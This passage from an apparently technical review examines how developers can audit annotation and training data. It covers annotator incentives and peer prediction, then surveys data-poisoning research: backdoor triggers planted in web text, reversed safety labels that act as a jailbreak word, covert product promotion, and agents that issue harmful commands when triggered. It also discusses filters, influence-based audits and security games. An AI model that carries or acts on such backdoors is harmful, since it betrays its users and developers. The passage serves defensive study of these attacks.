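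Gao and colleagues prove that the hybrid never needs fewer checks than flat pay if, with free effort and no checks, the shortcut is an equilibrium that everyone prefers to honest reporting. They show that the peer-prediction rules they examined meet this condition under some further assumptions. They also set a demanding standard for the hybrid, since honest reporting has to be the best equilibrium for everyone, not just an equilibrium. In the example, if the other annotators already read carefully, the hybrid keeps a newcomer honest without any checks, because she earns 26 cents by reading and 8 cents by picking the longer answer.

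Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result depends on three modelling choices. First, the model assumes that annotators earn a separate payment for each task, although tournaments that rank them against one another often motivate them for less money. Second, it fixes the payment for a checked task, although doubling that payment in the example would halve the checks needed under flat pay. Third, it assumes that annotators who make no effort all see exactly the same signal.

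In simulations by Xu and colleagues, with tournament pay and 50 workers making moderate effort, two simple agreement rules motivated workers better than checking 60% of tasks against the truth. Three other rules, which were more complex, did slightly less well than checking 50%. But the simulated workers who made no effort labelled at random, so they had no shortcut to agree on. Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism is strong where workers can agree on signals that take little effort to judge. In chatbot training, for example, it is easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

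A developer buying comparisons should therefore be wary of paying raters for agreement unless it can remove such cues, for example by matching the answers' lengths. Flat pay with checks is safer when experts can recognise the better answer. But on matters of taste or politics there is no trusted report to check against, so the advantage that Gao and colleagues prove for expert checks disappears.

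### Users who aren't paid

A chatbot's users may judge answers to their own questions better than a hired annotator could, but a developer can't fine them or withhold a bonus. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that gold questions and repeated questions are also unsuitable, because users choose their own prompts and have no obligation to answer twice.

They propose generating the two answers with different models, one of which is usually better. If the stronger model wins a share μ of careful comparisons, a user who pays attention to a share η of hers will choose it with probability

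½ + η(μ − ½).

With μ = 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, while a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The developer needs about 65 comparisons from each user to tell attentive users from random clickers, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. An algorithm estimates how attentive each user is, and the developer trains only on labels from users who seem attentive.

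A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if attentive users pick it 60% of the time (μ = 60%), or could be guessing on 80% of comparisons, if attentive users always pick it (μ = 100%). The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of μ. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to get one. In their analysis, they assume μ is the same for every user.

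A filter based on that assumption could exclude people with unusual tastes. Suppose the stronger model writes longer answers, and a user who likes short ones sincerely prefers each model half the time. Her record would look like that of someone choosing at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when win rates differ, which would help if people with similar tastes also ask similar questions. The filter would also miss someone who judges dishonestly on only one political subject, since she would still favour the stronger model overall.

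Discarding a casual clicker's labels gives her no reason to try harder, because she doesn't care what happens to them. But someone who wants to steer the model might hold back if she knew she risked losing all her influence.

### Penalties on honest dissent

Peer prediction has a similar problem with unusual tastes. If a careful annotator has the opposite preference from her colleagues on 40% of comparisons, her score in the earlier example falls from 0.32 to 0.06, even though she works just as hard. She could earn more by reporting what she expects the others to say, and the developer would then see more agreement than there really is.

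Audits that look for unusual opinions have the same effect. An auditor who sees only a rating of 10 can't tell whether the rater believes it or is exaggerating, so any penalty for that rating falls on honest raters as well as those who exaggerate.

Filtering can also change what the group appears to think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many recorded answers aren't real preferences, so the filtered result may be more accurate. But some of the removed annotators may have had real views they struggled to express consistently. A developer should at least compare the results with and without a filter before relying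 on it.

A developer can more safely audit the parts of a judgment that have right answers, which a reviewer can check without sharing the annotator's politics. The developer can ask annotators for a short reason and check whether it is true of the two answers being compared. If an annotator rejects an answer because it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a reviewer can look up the dose. The developer can also check whether annotators followed written guidelines, such as a rule that an answer revealing someone's home address always loses.

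Even an unreliable check of this kind can deter some misreporting. Suppose reviewers reject the reasons in 40% of dishonest batches and 10% of honest ones. With $2 to gain from lying and $40 to lose, the earlier deterrence condition gives an audit rate of 2 / ((0.4 − 0.1) × 40), or about one batch in six. These figures are invented, and the 40% may be optimistic, because an annotator can support a false verdict with a true but trivial reason, or ask a chatbot to write one. The developer also has to pay for the time annotators spend writing reasons.

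Guidelines are easier to enforce but can also suppress dissent. A rule that annotators must always prefer the more cautious medical answer would make every label checkable, but the five annotators' views about caution would no longer affect the model. A developer could decide which questions to leave open by using Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposed method, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. On data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected where the two conflicted. Where the range is wide, a reviewer's disagreement with an annotator is poor evidence of misconduct.

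## Deliberate poisoning: how little is enough and what an audit can catch

Some poisoned data is easier to judge than an exaggerated opinion. If a label rewards a chatbot for helping with a crime, a reviewer can reject it whatever the annotator's politics. But a poisoner may need to corrupt only a tiny share of the data, so the reviewer may never see the label.

### Poisoned web text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the larger models were trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with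 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

If an attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, a larger dataset gives no protection. Earlier studies measured poison as a percentage of the data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. A larger dataset would also make the poison harder to find, because a developer who can read only 10,000 documents would be checking a smaller share of the data.

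The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Making a model output gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker, though, and the study did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a product. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened as training on clean text continued.

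Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack from pretraining through to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they used only clean data to train each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a harmful command when it met a trigger. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents.

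The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which it issued the harmful command at least once. When the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the user's computer, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the largest model issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued it.

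In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the figure fell to 1.4%. So the 250-document result is not evidence that 250 web pages could give someone control of a finished agent. But the attack worked better on larger models, so these figures may understate the risk to commercial models, which have far more than 4 billion parameters.

### Poisoned demonstrations and preferences

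An annotator can also poison the feedback. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who wants a secret word to switch off a chatbot's safety training. They started with about 42,500 comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers, then added the word to some of the prompts and reversed the labels on those comparisons.

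Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger word was present, the model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44%. Corrupting the finished chatbot took about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. At that level, the trigger word made the chatbot give harmful answers even on subjects that the poisoned comparisons hadn't covered. An attack on a single subject succeeded with 3% of the comparisons poisoned.

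Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the labels may be impractical for a real attacker, and they assumed that nobody checked the labels. Their results suggest that the percentage of poisoned labels matters more than the absolute number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If that is right, poisoning a set of one million comparisons would take about 50,000 labels. The evidence is limited, however, and comes mainly from one run in which they trained the chatbot for longer on the same poisoned data.

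In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to covert advertising. They added comparisons that favoured answers praising or criticising a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The poison made up 1% of one preference dataset and about 5% of another, and they also put some of it in the demonstrations. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of the chatbot's answers mentioned the target in the intended tone and that share was rising.

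By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks worked. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of the answers praised the target. Criticism was harder to plant. A chatbot that brings up Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would soon be detected, but a less aggressive version might not be. The experiments used one 11-billion-parameter chatbot, which is small and old by current standards.

Poison can also work across several stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first poisoned only the demonstrations, so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. But when they also poisoned 1% of the preference data, about 22 poisoned demonstrations were enough for the attack to succeed every time on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.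 Poisoning only the preference data, at 1.5%, gave a success rate of 92.8%.

With a separate reward model, poisoning either the demonstrations or the preference data alone had almost no effect, even when 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Poisoning both worked on the larger models. Rando and Tramèr, however, report that their attack works even with clean demonstrations, so the threshold probably depends on the models and the details of training. In either case, a developer that tests each dataset separately may conclude that each is safe when the combination is not.

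Clean preference training doesn't always remove poison either. In a test on one small model in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack using poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning still succeeded more than half the time after such training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor also survived it almost unchanged. One possible reason is that preference training about harmful answers directly opposes a backdoor that produces them, but teaches an agent little about which commands to type.

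Ordinary performance tests barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in these experiments. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models were as accurate as a clean one when the trigger was absent. Some labelling clients wait to see how a batch affects their model before paying, but that check would not stop them from paying a poisoner.

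### Attackers with nothing to lose

Someone who poisons training data through an anonymous web page has no pay to lose, so no audit rate can meet the deterrence condition used for paid annotators. Even if detection also removes the gain from poisoning, the chance of detection needed to deter them rises to 100% as the penalty falls to zero.

A paid annotator who poisons data risks losing her contract, but whoever is behind the attack can compensate her. If the contract is worth $40 to her and an outsider offers $500, the labelling firm's penalties hardly matter. She might also be working under a false name and have taken the job for reasons other than pay.

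The poisoner still has to spend time writing and placing documents, and won't bother if the attack is too likely to fail. If an attack costs $500 to prepare and a working backdoor is worth $5,000, the attempt stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below 10%. So the developer may still be able to deter the poisoner, but only by lowering that chance.

### What a random audit catches

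If the developer audits a share f of the data at random and recognises poison with accuracy d, each poisoned item has a probability fd of being caught. With m poisoned items, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)^m,

and the average number caught is m × f × d.

The table applies this to numbers of poisoned items from the experiments. The audit shares and accuracies are invented.

| Data | Poisoned items | Share audited | Accuracy | Chance of at least one catch | Average number caught |
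|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 250 | One in a million | 50% | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| Web text | 250 | 1% | 50% | 71% | 1.25 |
| Web text | 250 | 100% | 50% | Nearly 100% | 125 |
| Reversed safety labels | 2,100 | 1% | 50% | Over 99.9% | 10.5 |
| Covert advertising | 3,500 | 1% | 5% | 83% | 1.75 |

A random audit of preference data has a good chance of finding poisoned comparisons. Checking one per cent of Rando and Tramèr's dataset, about 425 comparisons, would cost around $1,900 at the earlier price of $4.50 per check. The accuracy in the last row is lower because Baumgärtner and colleagues made their poisoned answers closely resemble the originals, and they consider such poison hard to detect.

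Pretraining data is harder to audit. A trillion tokens might come from a billion documents, so auditing one in a million would mean reading 1,000 documents, with almost no chance of finding any poison, while auditing 1% would mean reading 10 million.

Even then, the developer would catch only one or two of the 250 poisoned documents and leave the attack intact. It would have to remove 60% of them to get down to 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. At 50% accuracy, the developer would still miss about 125 even if it read every document.

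False alarms make the job harder still. If reviewers wrongly flag one in every thousand clean documents, auditing 10 million produces about 10,000 false alarms along with the one or two real catches, and someone then has to tell them apart.

The formula also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent. In practice, an auditor who overlooks one poisoned document may overlook the others for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that the auditor understands the attack and recognises every example, and a 50% chance that he recognises none, his average accuracy is still 50%, but the chance of catching at least one poisoned document in a 1% audit falls from 71% to 46%. Using auditors with different backgrounds and methods would help.

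### Tracing a catch to its source

Catching a poisoned document helps the developer much more if it can trace the document's source. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents come from one website, and the developer deletes the whole site once it confirms one poisoned page. A 1% audit then has a 71% chance of removing all 250 documents, instead of just one or two, and removes about 178 on average.

This can also deter some poisoners. The poisoner with a $500 cost and a $5,000 prize would give up if the chance of being caught were above 90%, which requires an audit rate of about 1.8% at 50% accuracy. If the developer deleted only the documents it caught, no realistic audit rate would deter that poisoner. The benefit shrinks if the poison is spread over many accounts. If every document comes from a different source, the average goes back to 1.25.

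Poison in paid annotation should be fairly easy to trace, since the firm knows which account supplied each label. It can recheck that account's other work, or discard it all if reviewers recognise only half of the poison. Poison from the web is harder to trace. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That much text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is more than twice the share that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

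A developer that found a few bad Wikipedia edits in its training data would want to remove only the responsible accounts' contributions, not all of Wikipedia. To do that, it would need to know which account made each edit and when. Many pretraining datasets combine text from millions of sites, so the developer has to record these details when it collects the text. Hu and colleagues argue that the origin of pretraining data should count as part of an agent's security.

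Deleting whole sources discards honest work, and a poisoner who knows the rule could get a rival's website removed by posting bad text in its comments. A developer could reduce the second risk by treating a site's own articles and its visitors' comments as separate sources.

Automatic filters can also supply leads. If a filter removes 99% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through has to submit 25,000. The filter then catches about 24,750 of them. A developer that investigates a sample of these, instead of discarding them all, could trace the source and remove the rest.

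Tracing is most useful before training. Afterwards, deleting the source doesn't change what the model has learned, and repeating a large training run is expensive. Further training on clean data may weaken the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found. But Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training had only deactivated their backdoor, since they could restore it by poisoning the preference training too.

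### Auditing the most influential data

The developer could focus its audits on the items that most affect the model, rather than auditing at random. It could look for those items with influence functions, which Kim and colleagues suggest for estimating harm.

For a training item z and a test prompt t, the estimated change in the model's error on t if z counted slightly more is proportional to

−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

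Here L is the model's error, and ∇L(z) describes how changing each parameter would change the error on z. The matrix H describes how those effects change as the parameters change. Roughly, z has a large influence on t if learning from z moves the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the error on t.

Better targeting would help a great deal, even if imperfect. If a ranking put 20% of the poisoned documents in the top 1%, auditing that 1% at 50% accuracy would catch about 25 of the 250, compared with 1.25 for a random 1%. If the audit covered only one document in a million, a ranking that made poisoned documents 1,000 times more likely to be selected would raise the chance of catching any from 0.01% to about 12%.

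Influence functions may not be accurate enough for this. For a model with 13 billion parameters, H has about 170 billion billion entries, so any practical method must approximate it. The formula also assumes small changes to a model that has finished learning, an assumption that large language models meet only loosely. Kim and colleagues give no figures for how accurate the estimates are on large models.

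A more basic difficulty is that the formula measures an item's influence on a particular prompt, and for a backdoor the relevant prompt contains the trigger, which the developer doesn't know. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned documents may seem to have no effect. Influence estimates therefore seem more useful after someone has discovered a backdoor, when the developer can use them to investigate which documents contributed to it.

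At that point, searching the data for the trigger would take less effort, but it wouldn't always work. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which the trigger didn't have to appear in the poisoned text. Influence estimates might be one of the few ways to find the source of such an attack.

For opinions or advertising, the developer can choose prompts in advance. It could ask the model about a range of companies and political subjects, then look for training items with an unusual influence on the answers. This would probably have worked against Baumgärtner and colleagues' more aggressive attacks, but it can't cover every company or subject.

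An attacker who expected this kind of audit could spread the effect over more items, so that none stands out. They could also submit harmless but unusual material to use up the auditors' time. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used influence functions to design an attack. A developer should therefore keep part of its budget for random audits, which an attacker can't avoid by making the poison look unimportant.

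An attack may need a minimum number of poisoned documents to work, so a developer that estimated the harm of each document separately could conclude that none was worth auditing. The developer would do better to estimate the combined effect of all the documents from one source, for instance by training a small model with and without them.

### Games between poisoner and filter

Before large language models became common, researchers were studying how poisoners adapt to filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang worked with simple classifiers that sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. The attacker adds up to 3% more training examples, aiming to make the classifier make as many mistakes as possible. The defender removes the examples that look most unusual, then trains on the rest.

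The researchers tested five kinds of filter. One removed examples far from the average of their category, and another those with no close neighbours. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters, because the attacks' designers hadn't taken filters into account.

Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to get past the filters. Placing the poisoned examples close together defeated the filter that looked for isolated ones, since each now had neighbours. For the other filters, they searched for the most damaging examples that would still pass. With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on a set of emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, despite the filters.

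The attacker in this game knows the clean data, the filter and the test the defender will use to evaluate the classifier. Real attackers usually know less, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The earlier attacks failed, but a filter that stops every known attack may only have faced attackers who weren't trying to evade it.

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) describes a game between an attacker who poisons data and a defender who filters it. Poison far from the centre of the data does more damage but is easier to filter out. A stronger filter removes more poison but also more honest data. An attacker who knows the filter's strength does best by placing poison just inside its limit, so the defender chooses the strength at random.

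An example with invented numbers shows why randomising between a weak and a strong filter helps. Extreme poison does 2 units of harm but gets past only the weak filter, while mild poison does 1 unit and gets past both. The weak filter discards honest data worth 0.2 units, and the strong filter discards honest data worth 0.8.

| Defender's policy | Average harm from the attacker's best poison | Average loss of honest data | Total |
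|---|---|---|---|
| Always weak | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Always strong | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Each half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When the defender tosses a coin, extreme poison gets through half the time and does 1 unit of harm on average, no more than mild poison does. The defender limits the attacker as well as by always using the strong filter, but loses less honest data. The same principle applied in the earlier audit of two batches, where the best policy left the provider indifferent between them.

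Ou and Samavi claim to prove that the game has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, but their proof leaves a rare exception, so their formal statement is only that such an equilibrium is "very unlikely" to exist. They tested random filters on 4,601 emails, with an attacker controlling 20% of the training data. Accuracy was 85.6% when the filter chose between two strengths and 86.1% when it chose among three. The difference is about seven emails in the test set, so it is little evidence that a third strength helps.

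Randomly varying the filter strength suits a spam filter, which the developer can retrain often and judge by its average accuracy, but it is less suitable for stopping a backdoor. In the example, extreme poison gets through half the time, and an attacker who needs to compromise only one released model may accept those odds.

More recent work has moved away from this kind of filter. Hu and colleagues' more effective poison reads like ordinary prose, so it need not lie far from the centre of the data. They conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Kim and colleagues still use randomisation, but to choose which items the developer inspects. For future work, Sanderson and colleagues suggest a Stackelberg analysis of attackers at several stages of training.

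Another approach is to train models in a way that tolerates some bad labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses attackers who can only reverse labels in an existing preference dataset, which is a weaker power than adding new comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods to resist such attackers, assuming they can reverse only a limited number of labels. It also cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need many of them to mislead preference training.

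Hu and colleagues think checking what an agent does is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. A backdoored agent still has to issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger. The developer can restrict the agent's access, screen its commands before they run, and ask a person to approve risky ones. These measures wouldn't stop a chatbot from recommending a particular company, because that attack needs no forbidden command.

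## What providers know about the audit and what each side learns

The attacker in Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's experiments knew exactly what the filter would remove. An annotator usually knows much less about audits. She may have seen a reviewer send back a colleague's work, or she may have no idea how often anyone checks.

### From full knowledge to none

In the earlier three-target example, the developer's best policy against a provider who knows the audit rates is to set coverage at 0.38 for safety comparisons and 0.22 for coding demonstrations. The provider then corrupts the coding demonstrations, which does less harm.

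The table shows the developer's expected loss under that policy and under a simpler one that spends everything on safety. A provider who has watched some past rounds treats the frequencies she saw as the true rates and breaks ties at random. A provider who has seen no past rounds assumes that nobody audits. The numbers are invented, as before.

| What the provider knows | Loss with 0.38 on safety, 0.22 on coding | Loss with 0.6 on safety |
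|---|---|---|
| The exact rates | 7.8 | 10 |
| Ten past rounds | 18 | 10 |
| One past round | 22 | 14 |
| Nothing | 31 | 20 |

The first policy does badly against a provider with incomplete knowledge. It makes safety and coding equally attractive, so small errors in her estimates decide which one she corrupts. Even after watching thousands of rounds, she would still choose safety about half the time, and the loss would stay near 19. Making safety less attractive than coding helps only if she has watched many rounds. With 0.42 on safety and 0.18 on coding, a provider who had watched 100 rounds would still prefer safety about 13% of the time.

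Watching also takes time and may attract attention. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013), each observation reduces the attacker's payoff, and after each one she decides whether to observe again or attack. She starts with a belief about the defender's policy and updates it as she watches. The defender is assumed to know her initial belief.

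If the provider initially thinks that each round is equally likely to bring an audit of safety, coding, chat or nothing, she expects to gain 5 by corrupting safety. Watching one round first would raise her expected gain to 5.2, because she would switch to coding if she saw an audit of safety. If watching also reduced her gain by 0.5, she would probably corrupt safety straight away.

An and colleagues also prove that she always stops eventually, because each new observation changes her belief less than the last while the cost stays the same. If she starts with no strong beliefs, she attacks once she has made more than

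M/λ − A − 1

observations, where M is the largest difference between succeeding and being caught on any target, λ is the cost of an observation and A is the number of things the defender might do in a round. At a cost of 0.1 per round, the provider in the example would watch at most 196 rounds, though she might stop much sooner. In their experiments, the defender did significantly better by planning for this behaviour than by using earlier methods. A developer would find it hard to copy them, since it would have to know what annotators believed before they saw any audits.

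### When the provider has to guess

A provider who can't observe anything might still work out the audit rates if she knows the developer's budget and potential losses. The two sides then play a simultaneous game, and the relevant solution is a Nash equilibrium, the kind described earlier.

In the three-target example, the developer still audits safety at a rate of 0.38 and coding at 0.22 in equilibrium. But the provider now corrupts safety one time in six and coding the rest of the time, which makes audits of the two equally valuable. The developer's expected loss rises from 7.8 to 11.7. In the inspection game, too, the developer audited at almost the same rate when it couldn't commit, but did worse.

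Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that this match between the policies holds for a large class of games, those in which a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. In these games, any policy that is best against an attacker who observes the rates is also a Nash equilibrium policy, so the defender doesn't have to work out whether the attacker observes them. Even without this condition, the match failed in very few of the paper's simulated games.

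The match has two limits that matter for training data. It often failed when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as an annotator can. It also requires an attacker who knows the defender's payoffs, which Korzhyk and colleagues concede is hard to justify in practice. An annotator who assumes that nobody checks isn't playing the equilibrium, and in the example the developer loses 31 as a result.

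### Is full knowledge the worst case?

Kim and colleagues claim that a policy robust to partial leakage will probably hold up in milder conditions. This is true for zero-sum games, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) prove in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* that in these games, the defender's best policy against a fully informed attacker does at least as well, on average, against one who has seen only a few rounds.

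The policy limits what the attacker can gain from any target, and in a zero-sum game this also limits the defender's loss. If the provider's gains in the three-target example equalled the developer's losses, the developer would put all its coverage on safety and lose at most 20, whatever the provider believed.

A defender might still do better by planning for a poorly informed attacker. Blum and colleagues show that the possible improvement shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of rounds the attacker has seen. For ten auditors who each check one target, with payoffs between −1 and 1, their proof limits the improvement to about 0.19 if the attacker has seen 1,000 rounds. The limit rises to 0.53, over a quarter of the payoff range, if the attacker has seen 100, so the proof rules out a large improvement only when the attacker has seen many rounds.

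The claim can fail badly outside zero-sum games. Blum and colleagues construct a game in which a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker loses almost 0.5 on the same scale, even when the attacker has seen many rounds. The claim also fails in the three-target example. The provider gains only a little more from safety than from coding, but the developer loses five times as much, so the developer benefits when she knows enough to choose coding.

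If the developer thinks the provider either knows the audit rates exactly or assumes there are no audits, it should spend everything on safety unless the chance that she knows the rates is above five in six. This policy raises the developer's loss by 2.2 if she knows the rates and lowers it by 11 if she assumes there are no audits.

Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who corrupts whatever will push the model furthest from its principles, which is close to the zero-sum case. Their claim is therefore reasonable for a determined poisoner. It is much weaker for someone who wants to save effort or promote a product, because the work she most wants to corrupt may not be where corruption does the most harm.

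### When the selected items leak

Kim and colleagues' claim also depends on whether a provider learns the audit rates or learns which items the developer has selected this time. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, show how much harm the second kind of leak can do, even in a zero-sum game.

Their example has four targets, and the defender can protect two at a time. If the attacker chooses target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if that target is protected and loses 2 if it isn't. For target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 if it is protected and loses 1 if it isn't. Without a leak, the defender should protect targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. Its average payoff is then 0 whatever the attacker does.

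Now suppose that the attacker always finds out whether target 1 is protected before choosing.

| How the defender chooses its two targets | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | −1.33 |
| The same coverages, spread over all six possible pairs | −0.89 |
| Always 1, plus 2 (five times in nine), 3 (twice) or 4 (twice) | −0.33 |

Under the first plan, learning about target 1 reveals the status of all four. The second plan has the same coverages but reveals less. The third plan, which is the best possible, always protects the target that leaks, so the attacker learns nothing by looking at it. The developer therefore has to plan which items to audit together, as well as each item's coverage. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, but it is manageable if only a few targets can leak.

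Applying this to annotation is an inference, but unlike airport police, the developer can wait until the data arrive before drawing the items to audit. The selection can leak only if the developer makes it earlier, for example by booking legal reviewers for a particular week or placing gold questions in a batch before sending it out. Annotators can also learn from past audits, as in the earlier game with one check in ten batches.

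### Publishing the rules or keeping them secret

Deterrence depends on the audit rate that annotators expect. In the earlier example, a rate just above 6.25% was enough to deter faking. But an annotator who thinks the rate is 3% expects faking to save her $2 and lose her only 96 cents in penalties, so she fakes.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude from this that a firm in their model gains nothing by concealing audits. But they assume that people never overestimate the audit rate. Annotators who believed the rate was 10% would behave well even if it was actually 2%, at least until they compared how often they had been audited.

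Keeping the rule itself secret can also backfire. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a stream of applicants and revises its rule as it learns from mistakes. Applicants can change some of their features to get accepted. If the current rule is secret, they respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it.

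Keeping the decision rule secret instead of publishing it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different original profiles that applicants can make look the same. Mistakes increase partly because people who would leave their features alone under a known rule now alter them, mistakenly hoping to succeed. This makes it harder for the decision-maker to tell what they were originally like.

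These results concern a fixed rule for accepting people, so they apply more to a labelling firm's automatic filters than to random audits. They also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly even after people had responded to it. The earlier 30-second filter doesn't meet that assumption, because careless annotators can evade it.

Annotators need to know the audit rate, the penalty and the standard of work, because these deter bad work. The developer can hide the answers to gold questions, the filter's exact cues and what it will audit next. Publishing audit details is less useful against people who poison web pages, because they have no pay to lose and would learn which data the developer rarely checks.

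### Learning what providers gain by cheating

A developer's own audits may be its main evidence of what providers gain from faking. Suppose it audits 6.25% of 10,000 batches, recognises 80% of the fakes it audits and catches 50. It can estimate that about 1,000 batches were fake, give or take 280 (a 95% range). But this doesn't show how many annotators would fake if it audited only 4%, and it can only find out by trying that rate and risking more bad data. If the developer never audits general chat, it also won't notice when providers start faking chat data.

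Researchers judge a method for learning audit rates by its regret, which here is how far the developer's total payoff falls short of what the best single policy in hindsight would have earned. If regret over T rounds grows like √T, as it did with the reweighting of annotators, halving the average shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds, compared with eight times as many if regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the average shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 0.01 at the first rate and 0.046 at the second.

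Balcan, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia studied this problem for security games in 2015. Their defender faces a sequence of attackers from a known list of types, in any order. Regret grows like √T if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack. If the defender sees only which target the attacker chose, their method achieves regret that grows like T^(2/3). Even the second case gives the defender more information than a developer usually has, because a developer may never notice that a label was corrupted.

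In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the firm doesn't know people's types in advance. In each round it sets its audit rates, one person responds, and the firm sees only its own payoff. When there is only one way to cheat, how fast the firm learns depends on how people's gains from cheating are distributed. If the gains are spread smoothly, with fewer people at each higher level, regret over T rounds grows like √T. If the gains can be concentrated at particular values, no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T^(2/3).

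Gains from faking are harder to learn about when many providers gain the same amount, because they all stop faking at the same audit rate. If every annotator on a project saves exactly $2 by faking, an audit rate of 6.2% deters nobody and 6.3% deters them all, so trying 5% and 6% doesn't show how close the auditor is to the rate that works. A labelling firm that pays a standard price for a standard task might well face this problem.

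The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of ways to cheat grows. For m ways, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's general bound on the total shortfall over T rounds is about T^((m+1)/(m+2)). At that rate, with five ways to cheat, halving the average shortfall would take 128 times as many rounds. Their proof that this rate is unavoidable covers only m = 1, so better methods may exist for larger m. The model also assumes that the firm can tell from its payoff whether it deterred each person. A developer that misses most fakes would need experts to check a random sample to learn even that.

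*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* considers a benefits office that knows its payments and penalties but not how many applicants of each type it will face. For n applicants and m types, its method has regret of order

n√(T m² log m).

The method works because the office can draw up a short list of nearly optimal policies without knowing the mix of applicants. It then picks policies from the list at random, with better odds for those that have done well so far. Doubling the number of types slightly more than doubles the regret bound.

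### When the data keep changing

That guarantee holds even if the mix of applicants changes every round, but it is relative to the best *fixed* policy, which may be poor when conditions change. Suppose a developer can audit one task each month, and auditing the right task prevents 10 units of harm. If providers corrupt safety data for six months and coding data for the next six, any fixed policy prevents 60 units over the year. Switching at the right time would prevent 120, so a method with zero regret could still allow half the harm.

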